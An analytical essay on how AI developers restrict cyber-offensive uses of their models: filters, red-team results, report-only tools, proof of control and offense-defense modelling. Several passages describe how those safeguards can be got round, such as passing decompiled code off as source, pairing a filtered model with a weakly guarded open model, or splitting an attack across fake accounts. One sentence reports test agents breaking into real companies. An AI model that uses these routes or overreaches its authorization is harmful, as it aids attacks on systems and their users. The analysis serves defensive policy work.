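### Blocking some tasks and allowing others

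Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. Benign use includes fixing known flaws, reading logs and analyzing malware. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems, and the filters still block a large share of it as a safety margin. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties and exploit writing. Prohibited use includes building ransomware and evading antivirus software.

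The filters aim to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate high-risk work differs from crime only in who is doing it and with what authorization. It expects to keep blocking this work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors", so the filters are designed to stop even a tester with a valid contract.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, has nearly the same filters but lets users look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the filters still block penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs, the machine code that a computer runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two stages of filtering. A small detector reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a request. If those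 numbers look suspicious, a second language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether to block it.

Anthropic expected these filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. That helps programmers a lot, but penetration testers would notice little difference because their testing is still blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a similar change to the Fable line, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code.

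The filters seem to hinder attackers considerably. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to get Opus 5 to complete a set of forbidden tasks and succeeded with one, using prompts written specifically for that task. Gray Swan, another outside firm, ran an automated attacker 150 times per task without success. But a criminal can still use the model for any step that the filters allow.

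### Does holding the source code signal a defender?

Anthropic lets users search source code for flaws because it thinks defenders do more of this work than attackers, who more often have only the compiled program. This is plausible for software whose maker keeps the code secret. Few people besides the maker's staff and contractors could give a model the source code for a bank's payment system, unless they had stolen it.

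Having the code for open-source software reveals almost nothing about the user. Anyone can download Linux or most of the code behind Chrome and Android. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attack chains that an unreleased model built against five major products, including these three. An attacker who wanted to find similar flaws could start with the same public code as the maintainers.

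An attacker can also disguise a compiled program as source code. Decompilers such as Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free in 2019, turn machine code back into something like source code. The result usually has meaningless variable names, but a language model can supply better ones.

The rule also blocks defenders who have no source code. A hospital may want to check the software in an infusion pump, or a factory may depend on a program whose maker has gone out of business. Anthropic accepts that people sometimes have innocent reasons to scan compiled programs.

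A better argument for the rule is that maintainers need to find flaws, while an attacker also needs to write an exploit, which Opus 5's filters block. This argument has weakened as other models have improved. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, can build complete exploits by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. An attacker could therefore find a flaw with Opus 5 and use GLM-5.3 to write the exploit.

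### Leaving cyber skills out of training

A filter hides an ability that a clever prompt might still unlock, but no prompt can unlock an ability the model never acquired. Anthropic first tried to weaken cyber skills selectively in Opus 4.7, in April 2026. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, could not remember another developer deliberately holding back a leading model in this way. Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, while it kept its strongest cyber abilities in the restricted Mythos models.

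Opus 5 became much better at them anyway. Anthropic ran these tests with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model at least caused a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

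Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them, which is roughly the split a developer would want. But its Firefox exploits had increased sixfold in one generation without any deliberate cyber training. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and completed one network, The Last Ones, in eight of ten attempts. On a similar network with some basic defenses, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

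Two months later, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1, the current restricted model, on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The next restricted model is ahead again, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, scoring 76.3% on the simulated operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. If Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, as it did with Opus 5, this keeps the general model about one release behind the restricted one.

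This is probably because writing exploits draws heavily on skills that any good programming model needs, such as understanding unfamiliar code and persisting after a failure. Removing those skills would make the model worse at its main job. Anthropic evidently didn't rely on the omission, since it gave Opus 5 nearly the same filters as Fable 5.

OpenAI instead gives extra training to a separate model. In June, it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive for vetted users only, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Either way, red teams need the restricted model and must be vetted to get it. Patchers can do a lot with the general model, though its severity ratings will be less reliable.

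### Tools that return only a report or a patch

Someone with direct access to a model can try to steer it toward an attack. Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. Its Claude Security tool runs Mythos on a codebase and returns a list of flaws, each with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. Users can't ask Mythos for anything else. If they want help applying the fix, they have to use the models their organization already has.

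This design suits patching tools especially well. Such a tool could write an exploit in an isolated environment, test the patch against it and then delete the exploit. The maintainer would get a tested fix without ever having the exploit.

An attacker can still use the output, starting from a list of unfixed flaws in someone else's software and learning from a suggested patch what is wrong. Anthropic describes Claude Security as scanning "code you own" but doesn't explain in its announcement how the tool checks ownership. A dishonest customer could presumably copy an open-source project into their own repository and scan it.

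One solution is to send scan results only to the people who maintain the software. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, maintainers enroll by submitting a pull request, and the service mainly accepts established projects that are important to security. New projects and forks (separately developed copies) usually don't qualify.

The service also gets around a shortage of reviewers. In six months Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but people had time to review only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Enrolled projects get reports immediately, without human review, so their maintainers must identify false alarms themselves. Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

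Red teams gain little from these tools because they need to direct the attack as it unfolds. An autonomous tester is a better fit, since the client mainly wants a final report. But the tester has to attack a live system to produce that report, so it needs a way to check who controls the system.

### Proof of control over the target

Certificate authorities have a similar problem with websites. They issue the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Before issuing one, the authority checks that the applicant controls the site by giving them a random code to put in a file there or in the domain's records in DNS, the public directory that links domain names to network addresses. This normally takes minutes, and the applicant doesn't have to reveal a name or profession.

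An AI developer could require the same proof before an agent attacks an address, as some commercial web scanners already do. In a penetration test, the client would post the code for the tester. A company with a bug bounty could publish the bounty's scope in a standard format on its own site, so an anonymous hunter's agent could check whether a server was included. Either would be much better evidence of permission than a contract pasted into a prompt.

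To enforce the rule, the developer would have to route the agent's traffic through a gateway that drops connections to unverified addresses. Such a gateway could also have prevented attacks like those of July 2026, when test agents broke into real companies. But many customers run the agent's commands on their own computers, so the developer sees only text and can't control where the traffic goes.

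Someone can also control a system without being authorized to test it. An intruder who has already planted a web shell on a server can use it to post the code. Changing a DNS record is stronger proof because it usually requires a separate account, but a rogue employee may have access to that account. The proof can also go out of date when a cloud company gives an address to someone else. From 2029, certificate authorities may rely on a domain check for only ten days, and an agent could repeat the check before every run.

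Red teams would find this method awkward. Machines inside a company often have private addresses that thousands of other organizations also use, so the address doesn't identify the owner. A team may also need to move through systems nobody listed in advance, or to phone employees, whom the method doesn't cover because it requires posting a code on a server.

The method is weakest for exploits in widely used software. An attacker can install a browser on a laptop, prove control of the laptop and ask for an exploit that also works on everyone else's copy. A tool that both attacked only verified targets and returned only a report would avoid most of this problem. Such a tool could let a small business use autonomous testing without having its staff vetted, but Anthropic currently accepts such limited-output products only for defensive work.

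### Stricter refusals for flagged accounts

A developer can tighten restrictions for users who look suspicious instead of relaxing them for approved users. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Most defenders would not have to apply for approval, and a wrongly flagged user would lose some help but keep their account.

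Even a mediocre flag can be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 10,000 users are attackers, and that the developer flags 60% of the attackers and 3% of the defenders. It flags 30 attackers and about 300 defenders, so attackers make up 9% of flagged users, compared with 0.5% of all users. In the earlier example, using the strict filter instead of the lenient one for everyone was worthwhile only if a missed attack did more than about 110 times as much harm as blocking a defender. If only flagged users get the strict filter, that threshold falls to about 5.5 times, assuming that everyone sends the same number of requests.

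The 300 defenders wouldn't be a random sample, though. A programmer who patches known flaws would rarely look suspicious, but a red team routinely asks for exploits, stolen-password tools and ways around antivirus software. An autonomous tester would send such requests even faster. If OpenAI flags accounts mainly by what they ask for, the stricter refusals will affect testers most.

Attackers can also open new accounts. Anthropic says companies trying to copy its models' abilities have used thousands of fake accounts. A well-funded hacking group could do the same, using each account to ask for one harmless-looking step of an attack. Flagging should work better against careless criminals than against a group like that.

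### Giving software makers a head start

Security researchers have long given software makers time to repair a flaw before publishing it, commonly up to 90 days. An AI developer can apply the same idea to a model by letting software makers and maintainers use it before everyone else. Anthropic describes Project Glasswing as this kind of early access, meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

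This approach requires vetting only the first users. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never have access to the model. The repairs also remove some flaws that attackers would otherwise have found later.

A head start helps penetration testers much less. They often find problems specific to one organization, such as a reused password, a forgotten server or an administrator account with too much access. No software maker can fix those with an update. The organization's testers have to look for them, and most testers don't have access to the model during the head start.

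The developer also can't choose how long the head start lasts, because a rival may release a similar model at any time. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues concluded that comparable models had arrived. Whether the head start was long enough depends largely on how fast people installed the fixes.

### Licenses, customer checks and export controls

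Governments could do some of the vetting. Since 2022, Singapore has required firms that sell penetration testing to hold a license, though companies that test only their own systems don't need one. An AI developer could accept such a license instead of running its own checks, which would help a two-person testing firm. But the license wouldn't show that a client had agreed to a test.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed customer-identification rules that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Identity checks could expose some criminals who run open-weight models on rented computers, where no model developer can block them. The checks would not stop criminals who use stolen identities or own their hardware.

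In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the developers of powerful models. Licensing could force all of these developers to have safeguards, but each would still have to distinguish testers from criminals.

Export controls are the oldest attempt to regulate hacking tools directly. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to its lists. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or command such software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They targeted companies selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording was so broad that researchers feared they would need a license to send details of a flaw to a foreign software maker. In 2015 HP withdrew from sponsoring a Pwn2Own hacking contest in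 Japan because of the rules.

In 2017, after years of complaints, the members exempted technical information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The exemptions depend on why the information is exchanged, so nobody has to vet each researcher. They mostly helped people who report and repair flaws. Companies that sell attack tools for authorized tests were still subject to the software controls, although American rules in force since 2022 let them supply many private customers abroad without a license.

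The software control applies to software "specially designed" for intrusion, which a general-purpose model probably isn't. A model such as GPT-6 Cyber would be a harder case. Governments can also place export controls on a particular model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026. After the US government lifted export controls on it, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organizations, but defenders abroad had to wait longer.

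### Which defenders each proposal serves

Most of these proposals help patchers more than testers. A patcher can usually work with a report or a fix, which is less dangerous in the wrong hands than a working attack. Proof of control is the clearest exception, because it would help automated testers of websites at least as much as patchers. Licensing also favors testers, but it requires a government to vet them.

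| Proposal | Red teams | Autonomous testers | Patchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block by task | No | No | Yes, if they have the source code and need no exploit |
| Leave out cyber training | Only with the restricted model | Only with the restricted model | Mostly, with weaker severity ratings |
| Return only a report or patch | Little | Possibly, if developers allow it | Yes |
| Require proof of control | Partly, for systems listed in advance | Yes, for websites and public servers | Yes, for their own projects |
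| Refuse more to flagged users | Poorly, since they resemble attackers | Poorly, for the same reason | Yes |
| Give a head start | Only selected teams | Little | Yes, and their users benefit too |
| License testing firms | Yes, if they sell tests | Only the firm that runs the tool | No effect |
| Exempt disclosure from export controls | Little | Little | Yes |

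## Whether restricting access helps defenders or attackers

Restricting access to a cyber-capable model slows defenders as well as attackers. It makes people safer only if it hinders attackers more than defenders, which depends on how much each side gains from better tools. Researchers discuss this as the offense-defense balance, or how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending.

### What the balance measures

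Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, start from a function that gives the attacker's expected success, S, when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D:

E[S] = F(A, D)

One measure of the balance is then the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, S*:

balance = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

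A higher balance means an easier attack. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on security and the cheapest successful break-in costs $200,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a balance of 5. If AI halves the cost of the break-in and changes nothing else, the balance rises to 10. Each balance applies only to a particular goal and particular opponents, so stealing a clinic's patient list and shutting down a power grid have different balances.

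The balance also differs from the number of attacks and from total harm. Suppose AI halves the cost of the company's protection too, so that $500,000 now buys the same security. The balance is back at 5, but a gang with $1 million can afford ten break-ins instead of five. Attacks could also get easier while harm falls, for example because better backups make recovery cheap. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* similarly argues that deaths in war don't measure the balance.

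In *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) doubts that there is a single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. If AI made everything in cybersecurity cheaper, defenders might gain more because they currently spend more, or attackers might use the savings to attack more often.

### When more bug finding helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply their function to zero-days. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender hasn't found. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then, for efforts up to N,

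E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days, flaws the defender hasn't found, because the two probably found different ones. The expected number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Better tools for everyone therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

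This is encouraging for anyone who wants to release strong models widely, but the formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. It is easy to add patching. If defenders fix only a share q of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes

E[S] = A × (N − qD) / N

When both sides put in the same effort x, the attacker's expected gain peaks at x = N / 2q. If q is below one half, that peak is above N, so the attacker's expected gain keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. If there are ten flaws and q is 20%, which is close to the early share of OpenAI's Linux findings that had reached maintainers, the attacker can still use eight of them after both sides have found all ten.

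The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code that needs protecting, which would delay the point at which defenders have found nearly every flaw.

### Other reasons to expect an advantage

Lohn, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks defenders can gain more from AI than attackers because defenders design the systems. They can slow suspicious connections, lock accounts after wrong passwords, or require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. To avoid setting off alarms, an attacker's agent may also have to run on small machines inside the target or send little data out. Lohn thinks AI will probably harden systems as long as it doesn't discover new flaws and tactics faster than defenders can respond, but he says this is far from guaranteed.

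The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more worried about the future. Its report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) found that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, mainly by letting them monitor huge networks and respond quickly, but gave three reasons this might change. The best results increasingly require long, expensive model runs. Defenders may be unable to afford these for all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Automating whole attacks would also remove the months of preparation that now limit sophisticated operations. And attackers can better tolerate an unreliable model, since a failed attack usually does them little harm, while a failed patch can take a hospital's systems offline.

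Costs from 2026 partly support the first of these reasons. OpenAI spent about $1.2 million searching a small part of the Linux kernel, while getting through AISI's hardest simulated network with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. But a search of Linux protects everyone who installs the fixes, and an attacker must pay again for each new network. Software makers can therefore bear high costs much better than an organization searching for mistakes in its own settings.

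In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI would help attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They graded the evidence of AI's effect on each step of attack and defense, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. They found at least some real-world examples of AI use at every stage of attack, but gave writing and deploying fixes the lowest grade. The grade for writing fixes is now out of date, since AI systems have patched hundreds of real flaws, while the grade for deploying fixes is less outdated.

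A group convened by the US National Academies reached a similar view in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which argues that AI can speed up reconnaissance and bug finding, while installing patches still requires several teams to coordinate carefully.

There is some experimental evidence against an attacker's advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports near-parity between AI attack and defense in live contests where agents had to protect their own services, keep them running and break into other teams' services. These contests are a fair test of skill under pressure, but they leave out slow approval processes and updates that conflict with other software. The paper recommends adding such obstacles to future tests. The results therefore don't contradict Guo and colleagues, who were largely concerned with those obstacles.

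### Four premises for restricting access

The case for giving defenders a head start needs all four of these premises:

1. Attackers have no equally good substitute for the restricted model.
2. The most important defenders get access to it.
3. Those defenders turn their access into fixes that people install.
4. They do so before attackers catch up.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. But if attackers already have an equally capable model, restricting access can only hurt defenders, and if nobody installs the fixes, the head start doesn't help them.

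### Attackers' substitutes

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute for restricted ones, because their developers can't withdraw them or close a criminal's account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, used a combined index of cyber tests and reached a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had broadly held.

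| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Three newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, until the files were public |

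AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with an American government institute, found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. By November, anyone could download its successor, which matched a model Anthropic had released in June. Neither the successor nor the Anthropic model completed AISI's hardest network.

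Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. Repeated runs help if a model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

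The NCSC's account of familiar weaknesses and cheap open models suggests that most attackers may not need the best model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that even mid-tier models give attackers a useful advantage against old or inconsistently patched systems. In 2025 CNAS found that AI's biggest benefit to attackers had been more convincing phishing messages, and that state-backed groups mostly used AI for research, translation and coding.

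Attackers have since become more ambitious. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services and uses such cases to argue for faster investment, so its conclusions need some caution. But these cases and the Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025 show that some serious attackers will use autonomous systems when they can get them.

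The premise is therefore weak for ordinary crime, where a restricted model would add little to what attackers already have. It is much stronger for new chains of exploits against hardened systems, which the severe thresholds in safety frameworks mainly describe. Even for those attacks, it may hold for only about half a year.

### Which defenders get access

When popular software has a flaw, an AI developer can protect millions of people by approving one company for access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* lists Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco among the launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

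Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, cite a finding by the security firm Mandiant that also supports careful selection. The four flaws attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in edge devices, which connect an organization's network to the outside world. Giving the makers of a few such devices early access to a strong model might prevent many break-ins.

Coverage is much worse for organizations that have to fix their own networks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls many of them "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, such organizations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap automated attacks would remove that protection. A small hospital of this kind may also lack the security controls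 needed for the higher tiers of verified access.

IAPS found that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved in the developers' programs than big technology firms were. Axios reported that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it was not yet offering the model to US government agencies but was discussing access with them. The programs have since grown, but the premise still holds better for software makers than for most of their customers.

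### From access to installed fixes

A developer can grant access in a day, but a fix may take months to reach every user. So far, most campaigns that use AI to find flaws have reported far more flaws than confirmed repairs.

Figures from before the strongest models give an idea of the delay. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after patches came out to fix half of the critical vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known exploited flaws. Mandiant found that the average time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Attackers were therefore often ready long before most defenders had finished patching. About 70% of the exploited flaws that Mandiant counted in 2023 were zero-days, which attackers used before any patch existed.

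A head start for software makers helps most with zero-days, because they can fix a flaw before attackers know about it. It helps less once a patch is out, because attackers may be able to turn the patch into an exploit with a weaker model. A successful early-access program for software makers therefore protects customers who update quickly but can temporarily increase the danger for those who don't.

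In October 2026, a wave of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other software led some people to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair the internet. He expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The strain on responders could also mean that the repair effort has reached its limit.

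Better technology could shorten the wait. Lohn recommends funding live patching, which updates a system without restarting it, so that a hospital wouldn't have to turn off a machine that patients need. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, including simulated hospitals to test them in. Such programs make access more likely to lead to installed fixes, but they take time.

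### Racing the next open-weight model

Suppose attackers get an equal model after five months (about 150 days). A software maker spends the first 60 days finding flaws and preparing patches, and its customers then install them at the pace Verizon measured. If half of the unpatched systems get the patch every 55 days, about 68% of systems will have it when attackers get the model.

That would be a worthwhile gain, but 32% of systems would remain exposed. The share would be much lower for browsers that update themselves and much higher for factories that stop their machines for maintenance once a year. Attackers could also start working from the patches on day 60, without waiting for an equally capable model.

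Defenders and attackers race again whenever a stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed. CNAS considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible with current development methods, while in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula defenders can eventually run out of flaws to find. If CNAS is right, defenders will need a new head start with every generation of models, but one good head start could have lasting benefits if careful redesign can make important programs nearly free of exploitable flaws. Lohn therefore also recommends funding software that engineers can mathematically prove secure.

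The National Academies expect access controls to give defenders some time but doubt that the controls will last as models spread around the world. That fits a gap of four to seven months, which is long enough to patch a browser several times but far too short to replace a hospital's old equipment.

### A simple model with invented figures

The benefit of restricting a model can be written as

benefit = a × f

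where a is the share of systems whose defenders have access, and f is the share of flaws they fix within the head start. A software maker's access counts for all the systems that run its software.

Under open release, more defenders get the model, but attackers get it on the same day. If b is the share of systems whose defenders use the openly released model, and g is the share of flaws they fix before attackers exploit them, the benefit of open release is b × g. Restriction is better when its benefit, a × f, is greater than b × g.

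The two cases below use invented figures.

| Invented figures | New flaws in a popular browser | Weaknesses in small organizations' networks |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered under restriction (a) | 80% | 5% |
| Flaws fixed within the head start (f) | 50% | 40% |
| Benefit of restriction (a × f) | 40% | 2% |
| Systems covered under open release (b) | 90% | 60% |
| Flaws fixed before attackers exploit them (g) | 10% | 10% |
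| Benefit of open release (b × g) | 9% | 6% |

Restricting access is clearly better for the browser, because a handful of approved engineers can protect most users. It is worse for small organizations, because the harm from blocking nearly all of them outweighs the benefit of slowing attackers, even though the few with access fix four times as many of their flaws as they would without a head start.

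Both results depend on the assumed percentages. If the browser's makers fixed only 10% of the flaws within the head start, the benefit of restriction would fall to 8%, slightly less than under open release. For the small organizations, restriction would do as well as open release if the program covered 15% of them instead of 5%.

Substitutes matter too. Let s be the share of attacks by people who already have an equal model. Defenders get no head start against those attacks, so the benefit of restriction becomes

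a × [(1 − s) × f + s × g]

If half of the attacks on the browser come from such people, the benefit falls from 40% to 24%, still well above 9%. If all of them do, the benefit is only 8%. In general, when every attacker has an equally capable model, restricting access only reduces the number of defenders who can use the restricted one.

Developers can also verify more defenders without releasing the model to everyone, but a larger group might leak access and shorten the head start. Raising the browser's coverage from 80% to 90% is worthwhile only if its defenders still fix at least 44% of the flaws in time. Raising the small organizations' coverage from 5% to 20% would be worthwhile even if the head start nearly disappeared, because they would still fix about 10% of their flaws before attackers exploited them.

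The model gives equal weight to a hospital and a game server, and to every flaw. It also leaves out the clues that patches give attackers. A developer would have to weight systems by the harm a break-in could cause. This weighting might favor restriction even at fairly low coverage, if break-ins at a few well-protected systems could cause most of the damage.

### Broad, narrow and differential access

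OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration". In its April action plan, it argues that advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly spread worldwide, so democratic countries should use their temporary lead to equip trusted defenders. More powerful models would require stricter checks and closer monitoring. OpenAI wants to prioritize companies that protect thousands or millions of others, and to reach small hospitals and water utilities through the security providers that already serve them. This would protect more organizations without requiring every hospital to learn to run a dangerous model.

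By August, OpenAI was describing a "narrowing window" for defenders to prepare. But it still decides case by case who gets GPT-6 Cyber, so it has restricted access to its strongest model more than the plan suggests.

Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. This makes most sense if the chosen organizations maintain software that many other people use. A small group is also easier to monitor, though outsiders still gained access through a contractor. Defenders outside the group had to find weaknesses in their own networks without the model. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to more defenders, so the two companies now disagree less than they did in April.

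*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general strategy called differential access. It says developers should promote low-risk abilities, such as tools that sort alerts, and choose which defenders get riskier ones first. For the most dangerous abilities, they should deny access by default but still give some defenders a way to prepare. Setting access by ability is more useful than debating whether a whole model should be open or closed, because one model can have abilities in all three groups. However, it depends on developers being able to separate those abilities reliably.

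Ee and Kraprayoon think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for using access to protect the organizations that most need help. They want governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders, and send engineers to install the tools. They compare a head start without this work to China's zero-Covid policy, which gave the country two years to prepare but ended in a deadly wave because vaccination of the elderly had lagged.

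They also recognize that restricting access delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check, and divides organizations into those that have the best tools and those that don't.

Critics who favor faster release emphasize those drawbacks. *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities remain vulnerable for longer when they have to wait for the best tools, while attackers continue regardless of American restrictions. This is persuasive if attackers' progress doesn't depend on what American companies release, but less so if foreign developers train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation), because restricting access could then also slow the foreign models that attackers would use instead.

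People who want tighter limits can point to the same open-weight models. AISI warns that releasing the files of a highly capable cyber model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because anyone can copy the files and remove the safeguards. On this view, vetting every user of a hosted model makes little sense if anyone can download a comparable one five months later. But several leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so limits in the United States or Britain alone would leave the main substitutes available. Such limits would also deprive defenders of models they can run privately.

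### Why testing, patching and exploit writing may need different rules

The case for broad access is strongest for patching, because maintainers can use tested fixes without controlling the model. But an overloaded project will benefit less from extra access than from another reviewer.

Restricting access for ordinary penetration testing probably hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers already have models that can help them exploit old flaws, weak passwords and badly configured servers. Restriction is easier to justify for tests of power grids and other critical systems, where a mistake or a stolen account could do much more damage and there are few enough operators to vet individually.

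Exploit writing needs at least two rules. When a known flaw has a public patch, attackers can often build an exploit with an open-weight model, and a defender may need an exploit to check that the patch works. Refusing the defender's request does little to stop attackers once good substitutes exist. The substitutes are still worse at building a new chain of exploits against a fully updated phone or browser, and the maker can protect most users with one update. A short period of restricted access is easiest to justify in this second case, provided the maker is among those with access and has enough engineers to fix the flaws in that time.
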